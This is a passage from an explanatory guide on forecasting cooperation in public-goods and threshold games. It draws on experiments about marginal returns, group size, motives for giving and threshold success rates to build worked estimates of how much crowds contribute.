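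An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, gave 32 students ten versions of a public-goods game on one handout, without any feedback. The students gave 20% of their tokens when the MPCR was 0.4 and 42% when it was 0.8. They could see both versions side by side and revise their answers, and many did. Struwe and colleagues cite a similar result by Gächter and Fages, whose participants gave more at the higher return after considering both. But the explanation isn't complete, because Struwe and colleagues also list laboratory experiments in which groups that each faced only one MPCR differed by 17 to 30 points in their first round, although those players knew that more rounds were coming.

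The evidence from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas is mixed too. *Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) summarises earlier findings that cooperation rises with the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls with the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. But Struwe and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and others in which students in a laboratory responded to changes in these payoffs and participants on Prolific barely did. In another experiment, by Capraro and others, players could transfer any part of a sum to a partner. A substantial number transferred exactly half of the sum regardless of the return, and a higher return mostly moved people from giving nothing to giving everything.

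If people will play the game just once, a forecaster should adjust the estimate only slightly for the MPCR. A much larger adjustment is justified if players will see several versions of the game, practise it or repeat it.

### Differences between countries and decades

Most of these experiments used students or online workers in a few rich countries. *The Cooperation Databank* is broader, covering 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, conducted in 78 societies with 356,283 participants. Experts coded each study on 312 variables, so a researcher can pick out the studies that resemble a particular game and pool their results. The pooled result is more useful to a forecaster than an average of the whole databank, which mixes many kinds of game.

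Cooperation has been fairly steady in the United States. A pooled analysis of American studies from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants, found a slight increase rather than the decline many people would expect, according to VU Amsterdam, the university of one of the lead authors. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 302 cooperation rates from 254 Chinese studies between 1999 and 2019. Cooperation rose there too, by more than in the United States and in less time. The increase went along with growth in income, urbanisation, higher education and internet access, but these all rose together, so the data can't show which of them mattered, if any did. Old American experiments are therefore still a usable guide to how often American players cooperate, while old Chinese experiments may give too low a figure for Chinese players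 today.

A pooled rate needs careful interpretation even when it covers the right country and decade. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* uses the overall cooperation rate from each study, or the percentage of the endowment contributed where players could give any amount. In a repeated game, the overall rate includes the late rounds, when giving has fallen. The pooled rate also combines shares of players with shares of money.

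Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, ran the same standard game for real money in 125 countries and territories, which makes the countries easier to compare. They used nationally representative samples totalling more than 50,000 people. Cooperation was widespread, and higher where income, life expectancy and life satisfaction were higher, so a forecast for a poorer country should lean towards the lower part of the usual range. According to The Optimist Daily (2026), *Homo cooperans*, a paper in *Science*, concludes that most people are willing to contribute to the common good but don't realise that most others are too.

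### Four motives for giving

Past cooperation rates are enough to predict the rate in a game much like earlier ones, but for a new kind of game it helps to know why people give, because people with different motives should respond differently to a change in the rules. Economists have mostly used four motives to explain giving: altruism, the pleasure of giving, dislike of unequal payoffs, and reciprocity.

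An altruist in the simplest model maximises

own payoff + α × the sum of the other players' payoffs

where α is again the value of another person's dollar. Giving a dollar costs the giver 1 − MPCR and brings each of the other N − 1 players the MPCR. The altruist gives if

α > (1 − MPCR) / ((N − 1) × MPCR)

In a group of four, the right-hand side is 0.5 at an MPCR of 0.4 and about 0.08 at 0.8, so doubling the return should persuade everyone whose α lies between those two values to give. Struwe and colleagues' result counts against this, unless hardly anyone has an α in that wide range. The model also implies that a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, since each dollar given has the same effect however much is already in the pool. An altruist of this kind would give as much in round 10 as in round 1, but Andreoni's players gave less in round 10.

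People may also enjoy giving itself, which economists call "warm glow". In that case the player maximises their own payoff plus a term that depends only on the size of their gift. People should then give more when giving costs them less, but the benefit to others should make no difference. Goeree and colleagues tested this by separately varying how much a contributed token returned to the giver and to each other player. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. The table shows contributions in groups of four, as a share of 25 tokens.

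| Return to the giver | Return to each other player | Tokens given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 2 cents | 20% |
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 42% |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 43% |
| 4 cents | 4 cents | 42% |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 57% |

In the first two rows the gift costs the giver the same 3 cents per token, but people gave twice as much when each token earned the others more, which warm glow alone cannot explain. Giving also doubled when the cost fell from 3 cents to 1 cent and the others' return stayed at 2 cents. Goeree and colleagues reproduced the pattern across all ten versions with a model that combines altruism with random error, in which players make a mistake less often the more money it loses them. Random error alone could not explain the effect of the others' return.

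Other players may dislike ending up with more or less than the people around them. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt, a player's utility is their own payoff, minus a penalty for each dollar by which others are ahead and another for each dollar by which the player is ahead. Suppose four players have $10 each and the MPCR is 0.4. If the other three give everything, a player who keeps the $10 earns $6 more than by giving it, but finishes $10 ahead of everyone else. The player gives only if each dollar of that lead feels like a loss of more than 60 cents. If the other three give nothing, a lone giver loses $6 and finishes $10 behind, so both money and the dislike of inequality are reasons to keep the $10. The model can explain why people match generous partners, but it does less to explain why strangers start at around half, because a group in which nobody gives is also equal.

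Konovalov and colleagues tested for this motive in groups of seven, where each person chose between two options. The safe option always paid £1. The cooperative option paid £1 if at least four people chose it and nothing otherwise, so a failed attempt left the cooperators with less than the others. In one variation the £1 became £2, which widened the possible gap, and in another a failed cooperator still got 50p, which narrowed it. Cooperation fell from 70% of choices to 44% in the first variation and 59% in the second, though the two changes should have had opposite effects if people were responding to inequality.

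That is awkward for the theory, but the evidence is thin. Only two groups played for £2, the fall to 59% was not statistically significant for individual choices, and in the first round the three versions did not differ significantly at all. The results are equally awkward for a broader model by Charness and Rabin, in which a player maximises

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × the lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × the total payoff]

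Here λ measures concern for others, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off player and the group as a whole. In Konovalov and colleagues' game, every term in the choice between the two options is proportional to the gap between the reward and the payment for failure, so changing the gap should not have affected people's choices. They had to modify the model to fit their data.

Reciprocity is the wish to treat others as they treat you. A simple model has α, the value a player puts on another person's dollar, rise with the share of their money the player expects the others to give. Suppose α is 0.8 times that share. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, giving is worthwhile only if α exceeds 0.5, so this player gives if they expect the others to give more than 62.5% of their money and otherwise gives nothing. Such players would respond to a change in the return mainly when it changed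 what they expected others to give, as Struwe and colleagues' participants seem to have done. They would also stop giving as their partners gave less than they expected.

Two results don't fit reciprocity. Andreoni's partners had just watched their group's giving collapse, but when he restarted the game with the same people, they went back to their original level. Reciprocity based on past treatment would have kept them near zero, so they must have thought of the restart as a fresh beginning. Marwell and Ames let college students make a first investment, then falsely told them that their group had put in 7%, 48% or 88% of its tokens. The students' final contributions were 43%, 50% and 44%, respectively. Each version had only about sixteen students, and they could not take back tokens they had already given, so the experiment probably understates how much people respond to others. Even so,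 a strong tendency to match should have produced a clear difference between the students told 7% and those told 88%.

No single motive accounts for all of these results, and different people probably have different motives. Altruism and reciprocity are the most useful for forecasting. Altruism explains why people give more when giving does more good, at least when they can compare one game with another, and reciprocity explains why they give more when they expect others to give.

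### A worked estimate

Suppose an experimenter gives 400 strangers $10 each, sorts them into groups of four, and has them play one public-goods game with an MPCR of 0.4. They cannot talk and will not play again. The closest match is Struwe and colleagues' low-return condition, where 244 people gave an average of 42% of their money. Marwell and Ames's experiments and Andreoni's first round support a slightly higher estimate. A reasonable starting estimate is an average contribution of 45%, or $4.50 per player.

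A reasonable range around the usual rate is 30% to 60%. Of the 19 averages from Struwe and colleagues' main experiments and Goeree and colleagues' handout, 17 fall inside it. The other two, 20% and 27%, come from games in which a gift did little good for others compared with what it cost. The range is a judgement based partly on these results, so they are not an independent test of it. Unusual players or rules can still move the rate outside the range, as happened with Marwell and Ames's economists and dormitory residents.

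The range is much wider than sampling error in a group of this size. If individual contributions have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the average of 400 players will usually fall within 3 points of the true mean for that game and population. Most of the uncertainty is about how this game and these players differ from earlier ones, and recruiting more people won't reduce it. In a single group of four, chance alone could easily put the average 15 points from the mean.

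At an MPCR of 0.8, 50% is a sensible estimate. Struwe and colleagues' two high-return conditions averaged 42% and 47%, but first rounds of repeated games suggest 60% or more, so the upper end of the range should rise to about 70%. The estimate assumes a small group. Isaac and colleagues found that groups of 40 or 100 gave more at low returns than small groups had.

The 45% is a share of the money, so it doesn't apply directly to a game in which players must give all or nothing. In 1977 Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups of eight choose between two options without discussing the game, and 31% cooperated. A forecaster who can't find a more similar game should still use the range of 30% to 60%, but with less confidence that the rate will be near the middle.

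A first-round figure is a bad forecast for a repeated game. Andreoni's partners gave 48% in their first round. Applying that rate to all ten rounds would have predicted 241 tokens per player instead of the actual 166, and would have overestimated giving in the last round by a factor of four. The mistake matters less when the return is high, since van den Berg and colleagues' participants still gave 61% in round ten at the highest MPCR. Conversely, using the partners' ten-round average of 33% to predict a one-shot game would underestimate giving.

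## Adjusting the estimate for the size of the crowd

The starting estimate of 45% comes mostly from groups of four or five. How group size affects cooperation depends partly on how adding players changes the payoffs. If the MPCR stays the same, each dollar given does more good in a larger group, and people tend to give more. If the group's total gain per dollar stays the same, each person's share of it shrinks, and people give about as much or somewhat less. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* cites studies that found that group size had a negative effect, a positive one or no clear effect, and differences in the payoff rules explain part of the disagreement.

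### Two ways to add players

Suppose a game with four players and an MPCR of 0.4 grows to 100 players. With four players, a dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to each, or $1.60 in total. If each of the 100 players still gets 40 cents, the dollar returns $40 in total. If the total stays at $1.60, each player gets 1.6 cents. Most experiments with large groups fall between these extremes.

| Players | MPCR | Group's return per dollar | Minimum MPCR (1/N) | MPCR minus 1/N |
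|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | $1.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.40 | $40.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.04 | $4.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.02 | $2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.016 | $1.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The last column shows how far the MPCR exceeds the level at which the group breaks even. Moving from 4 players at an MPCR of 0.4 to 100 players at 0.04 raises the group's return but narrows this gap, so a forecaster has to know which matters more.

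An altruist gives only if α, the value they place on another person's dollar, exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.5 in the group of four. In the group of 100, it is 0.24 at an MPCR of 0.04 and 0.49 at an MPCR of 0.02. In a very large crowd, it is close to 1 divided by the group's return. Altruism alone therefore gives no reason to expect less giving from a million players than from a thousand if the group's return is the same.

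### Experiments with a fixed MPCR

Isaac, Walker and Williams ran the first experiments with groups of 40 and 100 in 1994. Few laboratories could seat or pay so many people, so in about 90% of the sessions, economics students played for extra course credit and made their ten decisions over several days. According to the summary in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), larger groups gave more when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.30 but not when it was 0.75.

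Seven of the groups of 40 had an MPCR of only 0.03, so each dollar contributed returned $1.20 to the group. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) reports that these groups gave less at first than groups of the same size with higher returns, and that their giving fell much faster. One of the seven played for cash in a single session. Its giving fell to about 5% in round five and to zero in round ten, the only case in these experiments where a large group did what theory predicts.

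Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited people from the general population for online groups of 10, 40 and 100, with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.3. Pereda and colleagues report that larger groups gave more and their giving fell more slowly, but the share of free riders was the same at every size. Weimann and colleagues call the effect of size significant but weak. In this experiment and most of the 1994 sessions, players who missed a round were counted as giving nothing, so the reported rates are lower than the rates among people who made a choice.

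Group size also mattered mainly at low returns in experiments with smaller groups. In Isaac and Walker's 1988 experiments, groups of ten gave much more than groups of four at an MPCR of 0.3, but only slightly more at 0.75. Going from four people to ten raised the group's total return on each dollar contributed from $1.20 to $3 at the lower MPCR, and from $3 to $7.50 at the higher one. An increase in the group's return therefore seems to matter most when that return is low to begin with.

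### The linked laboratories

Weimann and colleagues tested much lower MPCRs in four German laboratories connected over the internet. A silent video link showed participants that the other players were real. The study included 5,160 students. Each received 120 euro cents per round for ten rounds, stayed in the same group, and saw the group's average contribution after every round. Spreading a group of eight over all four laboratories, instead of seating it in one, made no measurable difference to its behavior.

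The experiments in the linked laboratories covered 13 combinations of group size and MPCR, with eight groups in each. The table sorts the combinations by the group's return.

| Group's return per euro | Group sizes | Given in first round | Given over all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20, 30, 60 | 25%, 26%, 26% | 12%, 10%, 11% |
| €1.60 | 40 | 35% | 16% |
| €1.80 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| €2.00 | 8, 100 | 42%, 32% | 27%, 13% |
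| €2.40 | 40, 60 | 36%, 36% | 19%, 20% |
| €3.60 | 30, 60 | 37%, 40% | 26%, 26% |
| €4.00 | 100 | 39% | 23% |
| €4.80 | 40 | 42% | 31% |

All of these groups gave well above zero in the first round, even when a player got back only 2 cents per euro. This counts against Olson's prediction that large groups will not act in their common interest. But small changes in the MPCR had large effects. Doubling it from 0.02 to 0.04 raised giving over all ten rounds from 11% to 20% in groups of 60 and from 13% to 23% in groups of 100. Adding players at the same MPCR had a smaller positive effect: going from 60 to 100 players raised first-round giving from 26% to 32% at an MPCR of 0.02 and from 36% to 39% at 0.04.

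Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups with a very low MPCR can provide a public good as well as small groups with a high one. Their main evidence is that groups of 100 at an MPCR of 0.04 gave almost as much as groups of eight at 0.25. But each euro contributed returned a total of €4 to the larger group, twice the €2 it returned to the smaller one. When the total return was €2 per euro for both, the groups of 100 gave half as much as the groups of eight over the ten rounds.

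Among groups of 20 or more, size made almost no difference when the group's return was the same. Groups of 20, 30 and 60 with a return of €1.20 all gave about a quarter of their money in the first round. The two groups with a return of €2.40 also gave shares within a few percentage points of each other, as did the two with a return of €3.60.

### The MPCR-distance explanation

Weimann and colleagues explain their results by the difference between the MPCR and 1/N, which they call the MPCR-distance. They argue that people cooperate when they can easily see that everyone gains if everyone gives, and are confident that others see it too. A larger distance makes the joint gain more obvious. Once it is obvious enough, increasing the distance further should have little effect on cooperation.

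The explanation fits the earlier experiments on small groups. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014), in *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, calculated the distances for Isaac and Walker's groups. At an MPCR of 0.3, going from four to ten players increased the distance from 0.05 to 0.20, and giving rose sharply. At an MPCR of 0.75, adding the same number of players increased the distance from 0.50 to 0.65, and giving hardly changed.

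The team formed this hypothesis after the first five combinations in the linked laboratories, then ran eight more to test it. They compared it with two simpler measures, the group's return and the share of members who must give for the givers to break even. The distance and its square fit best in eight of twelve regressions. The break-even share fit best in two, both of which used individual contributions in the first round.

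The break-even share is 1 divided by the group's return, so the two measures rank games in the same order. With 100 players at an MPCR of 0.04, the group's return is $4 per dollar, and 25 people must give for each of them to get their money back. The distance has predicted averages over ten rounds better, but the group's return does at least as well for individual first choices, which are the closest match to a one-shot game.

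The measures differ most in very large crowds. If the group's return stays fixed, the distance shrinks towards zero as players join, so the explanation predicts that giving will decline. An experiment with 1,000 players tests this prediction.

### From 100 players to 1,000

Pereda and colleagues recruited Spanish volunteers for online games that lasted two weeks. Each day, players received 10 points and had 24 hours to decide how many to put in the pool. One game began with 92 players at an MPCR of 0.1, so a player got back a tenth of each point they contributed. Another began with 933 players at an MPCR of 0.01, so a player got back a hundredth. In both games, each contributed point returned about 10 points to the group as a whole.

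The averages in the two games were nearly the same throughout. Across all the games in the study, players gave 47% of their points on the first day. In these two games, the average rose slightly for two or three days and then fell, more slowly than in most laboratory experiments. The mix of players was similar too. In both games, 9% of players gave at least 80% of their points every day, while 15% in the smaller game and 13% in the larger one never gave more than 20%.

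The MPCR-distance was about 0.09 in the smaller game and 0.009 in the larger. The curve that Weimann and colleagues fitted to their own groups would predict average giving of about 29% and 13%, respectively. There was no such gap, which is evidence against using the distance to forecast behaviour in very large crowds. The group's return correctly predicts this result, because it was the same in both games.

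Pereda and colleagues ran only one group of each size, and they name this lack of repetition as their main limitation. In later rounds, everyone in a group reacts to the same average, so a thousand players provide little more than one independent observation. On the first day, nobody has yet seen what anyone else did, so each choice is independent. If individual contributions vary by about 30 points, as in Struwe and colleagues' experiments, a first-day comparison of 92 people with 933 should reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, but could miss a smaller one.

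Four more groups of about 100 people saw how many players had given each amount. Two of these groups did not see the average, and their members moved towards giving everything or nothing, although the group averages stayed similar to those in the other games. A forecast for a repeated game may therefore correctly predict the share of money given but not the share of players who give everything.

### When players divide the benefit

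When the group's return is held fixed, enlarging a very small group can reduce cooperation. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) reports two experiments with American online workers in which group size had opposite effects.

In the public-goods game, players had 10 cents each and an MPCR of 0.5, in groups of either 4 or 40. In the many-player prisoner's dilemma, played in groups of 2 or 11, a player could keep 10 cents or give it up to create a benefit of 30 cents for the others to divide. A cooperator's partner got all 30 cents in a pair, while each of the ten others got 3 cents in a group of 11.

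The results can be used to compare altruism with dislike of inequality. The table shows how large α, the penalty per dollar of being ahead, must be for a player to cooperate when everyone else does.

| Game | Players | Altruism needed | Dislike of being ahead needed | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 39% of money |
| Public goods | 40 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 69% of money |
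| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 41% of players |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 26% of players |

Altruism explains why cooperation rises in the large public-goods game, where a contribution helps 39 people instead of three. It does not explain why cooperation falls in the large prisoner's dilemma, where the total benefit to others is always 30 cents. Dislike of inequality explains that fall, because someone who defects against one cooperator ends up 40 cents ahead, but someone who defects against ten ends up only 13 cents ahead of each, so defecting feels less unfair. Barcelo and Capraro note that Charness and Rabin's model predicts both changes, because concern for the group's total raises cooperation in the large public-goods game and dislike of inequality lowers it in the large prisoner's dilemma. Barcelo and Capraro also propose a model that predicts the direction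 of both changes from a single motive, the wish to maximise the group's total, but most of its predicted rates are far from the actual ones.

The rise in the public-goods game is well supported, although each version had only about 65 players. The fall in the prisoner's dilemma is less certain, because with about 75 players in each version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 points.

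Two other studies suggest that cooperation falls mainly while groups are still small. Barcelo and Capraro cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, while groups of three, four and five did not differ significantly. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports one-shot public-goods games with 4, 20 or 40 players. When the group's return was fixed, groups of 20 cooperated less, but groups of 40 did not. These results and those from the linked laboratories suggest allowing for a modest drop between a handful of players and a few dozen, and little or none after that.

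### When the benefit levels off

Many real public goods have a limit. Once the first volunteers have cleaned up a park, for example, others have nothing left to do. Capraro and Barcelo built such a limit into their game with Groups A and B. Each person who joined A raised everyone's payoff by 5 cents until A had ten members, after which extra members added nothing. People in B always earned 10 cents more than people in A. The experiment had 1,195 participants, about 100 at each of twelve game sizes, from 3 to 100 players.

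Cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per added player up to groups of 15. It then fell by about 0.18 points per added player up to groups of 100, a total drop of 15 points. The early rise fits the standard public-goods game, since more players could create a larger benefit. Beyond ten players, the maximum benefit stayed the same, and each person had more reason to think others would provide it.

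The exact group size at which cooperation peaks is uncertain. With 100 people at each size, chance alone can easily move a rate by 5 percentage points, and Capraro and Barcelo chose 15 as the turning point after seeing the results. The fit of a simple curve that rises and then falls was not statistically significant. A forecaster should still ask how many contributions a project can use, because the higher rates from ordinary public-goods games with a fixed MPCR don't apply to a crowd far larger than that number.

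### Money compared with a real public good

The public good in these experiments is money for the other participants. In *CO2 Emission Reduction*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues replaced it with a benefit to the world. German students again received 120 cents in each of ten rounds, but the experimenters used contributions to buy and cancel European carbon emission permits. At about €7 a tonne, contributing all 120 cents cancelled permits for roughly 170 kilograms of emissions, a reduction too small for the contributor to notice any benefit.

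| Public good | Players | Feedback on the group | First round | Tenth round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | Yes | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Money | 60 | Yes | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| Permits | 30 | Yes | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| Permits | 60 | Yes | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| Money | 30 | No | 32% | 17% | 24% |
| Permits | 30 | No | 27% | 31% | 27% |

At first, the students gave less for permits than for money, but their giving for permits remained fairly stable, and by the tenth round they were giving much more for permits. Group size had no significant effect on giving for permits, which is unsurprising, because the climate affects billions of people whether the group has 30 members or 60.

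Weimann and colleagues suggest that the students compared themselves with the many people outside the laboratory, whose efforts did not change from round to round. A simpler explanation is that some students valued cutting emissions, or enjoyed giving to a good cause, and cared little what the others gave. Both explanations predict stable giving, so the experiment can't separate them. It also changed both the kind of benefit and the MPCR, which was 0.06 in the money games and practically zero for permits.

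The results show that people can keep giving even when their personal return disappears. They also suggest that money games may not reliably predict support for a particular cause. Weimann and colleagues cite work by Goeschl and others in which people's contributions in an abstract public-goods game were only weakly related to how much they spent on emission permits.

### Neighbours in a large group

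Cooperation can last longer in a large group if each member also deals with one or two others individually. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues) tested this with 646 American online workers in groups that averaged 39 people. In each of 20 rounds, players first contributed to a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. They then played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two fixed neighbours. In half the sessions, players could see what their neighbours had put in the pool.

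People gave 29 percentage points more of their money on average where contributions were visible than where they were hidden. Giving fell steadily where contributions were hidden, but did not fall significantly where they were visible. Players refused to cooperate with neighbours who had contributed less than they had. A low contributor gave about 2 more of their 20 units in the next round when both neighbours refused, but refusal by just one neighbour had no effect.

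A second experiment used a pool of 1,000 people and gave each player one partner. Contributions again stayed stable when they were visible, but the difference in average giving was only about 7 points. Pereda and colleagues object that players joined this game four at a time and learned only one other person's choice, so they never really took part in a large group. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how people react to a crowd's behaviour. It matters less for the finding about neighbours, because Hauser and colleagues wanted to know whether local dealings are enough to sustain cooperation when players can't observe the whole group.

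A strictly anonymous game rules out this kind of pressure, but many real mass choices are only partly anonymous. If people will tell their families or colleagues what they chose, or if others can check, the cooperation rate from an anonymous experiment is probably too low.

### From 1,000 players to millions

No experiment here had more than about 1,000 players in one game. A forecast for a game with millions of players therefore depends on whether anything that affects people's choices keeps changing as groups grow beyond that size.

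The personal return is already negligible. In Pereda and colleagues' larger game, a player who gave all 10 points got back a tenth of a point. With a million players and the same group return, it would be a ten-thousandth of a point, and someone who ignored the first amount would presumably ignore the second. However, the benefit to each of the other players shrinks in the same way, while the number of people who receive it grows. The forecast therefore relies on the plausible but untested assumption that players still care about the total when it consists of a million amounts that nobody would notice.

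Evidence from outside the laboratory gives it some support. Zhang and Zhu (2011), as described by Weimann and colleagues, studied contributions to Wikipedia when the Chinese government blocked the site for about a year. People contributed more when the group was larger, and those who seemed to care more about social benefits reacted more strongly to the change. Wikipedia is equally useful to each reader however many there are, so the study supports extrapolation only for benefits that everyone receives in full.

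A second difference is that players in most of these experiments saw the group's average after every round, while members of a real crowd may never learn what the others did. This doesn't affect a one-shot forecast based on first-round choices, because people make those choices before any feedback. For a repeated game without feedback, a forecaster should expect cooperation to decline less. In the money games with 30 players, giving fell from 40% to 5% with feedback and from 32% to 17% without it.

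Dropouts can change the reported rate of cooperation even if the players' choices stay the same. On average, 12% of the people who signed up for Pereda and colleagues' games never made a first choice, and by the last day 18% were missing. People who later dropped out had mostly contributed similar amounts to everyone else, so the averages were probably not badly distorted. But if players give 47% of their money and 12% of the people who signed up never play, the contributions are only 41% of what everyone who signed up could have given. A real crowd may have far more absentees, so forecasters have to state whether they count them.

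The following estimates are reasonable for a one-shot public-goods game with at least a few dozen players. They come from first-round choices in the linked laboratories and in Pereda and colleagues' games. The laboratory figures are a few points higher here because the small groups in those laboratories also started slightly below 45%.

| Group's return per dollar | Estimated share of money given |
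|---|---|
| $1.20 | 30% |
| $2 | 35% |
| $4 | 42% |
| $10 | 47% |

Suppose 100,000 strangers each receive $10, and an organiser doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. The MPCR is only 0.00002, but the group's return is $2 per dollar, so the estimate is 35%. A range of 20% to 50% is sensible, since nobody has tested a crowd of that size. When the group's return is far above $10 per dollar, the evidence is too mixed for a precise figure. Barcelo and Capraro's groups of 40 gave 69% with a return of $20 per dollar, but Isaac, Walker and Williams found that adding players did not increase contributions at the highest MPCR they tested.

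## Estimating whether a crowd will reach a threshold

A group that gives 40% of its money instead of 45% does only slightly worse in an ordinary public-goods game, but in a threshold game that difference can decide whether the group gets anything. A forecaster therefore has to convert the expected cooperation rate into a probability of reaching the threshold. When players know the threshold, they also tend to aim for it, so the cooperation rate can be far from the usual 45%.

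### How the number of contributors changes the result

Suppose 100 players each decide whether to pay $1. If at least 50 pay, all 100 players receive $3. If fewer pay, nobody receives anything and the contributors lose their dollar.

| Contributors | Each contributor's gain | Each non-contributor's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 40 | –$1 | $0 | –$40 |
| 49 | –$1 | $0 | –$49 |
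| 50 | $2 | $3 | $250 |
| 70 | $2 | $3 | $230 |
| 100 | $2 | – | $200 |

The worst result is 49 contributors, one short of the threshold. The fiftieth contributor turns a loss of $49 into a gain of $250, and each one after that costs the group another dollar without adding to the benefit.

Two crowds with the same average cooperation rate can therefore have very different payoffs. A crowd that always has 45 contributors loses $45 each time. A crowd that has 30 contributors half the time and 60 the other half also averages 45, but it gains $105 on average.

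The size of the crowd matters too. The table shows the chance of success if every player contributes independently with the same probability.

| Each player's chance of contributing | 5 players, 3 needed | 100 players, 50 needed | 1 million players, 500,000 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 87% | Almost 100% |

In a crowd of a million, individual differences average out, so a crowd whose cooperation rate is 5 points below the threshold is almost certain to fail. But a forecaster never knows the rate that precisely. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the forecast is 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, which puts about 87% of the probability between 30% and 60%. The chance of reaching the threshold is then about 34% with 100 players and 31% with a million. These chances are similar because nearly all of the uncertainty is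 about the rate, so a larger crowd is about as likely to succeed unless its size changes how people choose.

### How often small groups succeed

Groups that can't talk often miss the threshold, and often overshoot it when they succeed. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983), small groups played a game in which each person could contribute a fixed sum, and everyone benefited if at least a set number did. Groups that couldn't communicate fell short 35% of the time. Slightly more than half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed, so fewer than a third of the groups that couldn't communicate got the number exactly right.

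Groups that could talk agreed on who would contribute, and they always got the benefit. Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that this worked because each chosen contributor knew the others were relying on them. An anonymous crowd can't make such an agreement, so these groups' success rates are of little use for predicting what it will do.

Groups with a known threshold seem to aim for it. Alberti and Cartwright (2010) tested this in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* with 120 students at the University of Kent, who played 25 rounds in fixed groups of five and learned their group's total after each round. Students could give any number of their tokens, and got back what they gave if the group fell short. In every version of the game, the bonuses for success added up to twice the number of tokens needed.

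| Tokens per player | Group total needed | Share of tokens needed | Share given | Rounds in which groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 18% | 19% | 70% |
| 70 | 125 | 36% | 35% | 60% |
| 55 | 125 | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| 30 | 125 | 83% | 83% | 65% |
| 55 | 250 | 91% | 90% | 71% |

The students gave almost exactly the share that the threshold required, whether that was 18% or 91%. A forecaster who applied the usual 45% to every version would have been badly wrong in three of the five. The students' shares are averages over many rounds in which groups could correct their mistakes, so people who choose only once would probably match the threshold less closely.

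Groups that needed 45% of their tokens did worst, although they gave the right amount on average. Their totals were 15 tokens away from the threshold in a typical round, while the totals of groups that needed 18%, 83% or 91% were only about 5 or 6 away. Alberti and Cartwright think the middle case creates the most conflict. When a group needs nearly all of its tokens, nobody can hold back much without causing failure, and when it needs few, a player saves little by free riding. In between, a player can save a lot by free riding and hope someone else will make up the difference.

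The evidence for this explanation is limited, because only four groups played the middle version and five played each of the others. The 50% success rate is better supported, since earlier groups playing with the same numbers succeeded in 44% to 63% of rounds. With practice, the groups that needed 45% went from succeeding in 60% of the first five rounds to 35% of the last five, while those that needed 83% improved from 44% to 72%.

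A larger benefit makes success more likely. Researchers measure the size of the benefit with the step return, which is the benefit to the whole group divided by the smallest total contribution that produces it. In the 100-player game, the benefit is worth $300 and requires $50 in contributions, so the step return is 6. According to Alberti and Cartwright, a meta-analysis by Croson and Marks (2000) put the typical success rate at 40% to 60%. Croson and Marks also ran their own experiment with groups of five, in which they changed only the size of the benefit.

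| Step return | Rounds in which groups succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 63% |

Raising the step return from 1.2 to 2 nearly doubled the success rate, and raising it further to 3 added little. With four groups at each level, the difference between 2 and 3 could easily be chance. Across several studies, Alberti and Cartwright estimated that each extra unit of step return raised success by about 7 percentage points.

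In the same comparison, groups of ten succeeded 28 points less often than groups of five. That estimate is uncertain because it fell to 15 points and lost statistical significance when Alberti and Cartwright included more features of the games, and because most of the ten-player figures each came from a single group. Groups of ten with high step returns did reasonably well. One with a step return of 6 succeeded in 60% of rounds, and two with a step return of 8 succeeded in 48% and 71%.

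*Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution* reports that players in groups of five gave more when they could choose any amount than when they had to give all or nothing. A forecaster should therefore lower a contribution rate taken from games with partial giving before applying it to a choice between two buttons.

### Fear, greed and refunds

A player may have two selfish reasons not to contribute, which psychologists call fear and greed. In the 100-player game, fear is the worry about losing $1 if the crowd falls short, and greed is the wish to end up $1 ahead of the contributors if it succeeds. *Provision of step-level public goods* (Rapoport and Eshed-Levy, 1989) tested the two motives separately with 12 groups of five, in which three contributors were enough to reach the threshold. Each group played one game with both motives, one without fear and one without greed.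 Both motives discouraged people from contributing, but greed had the larger effect.

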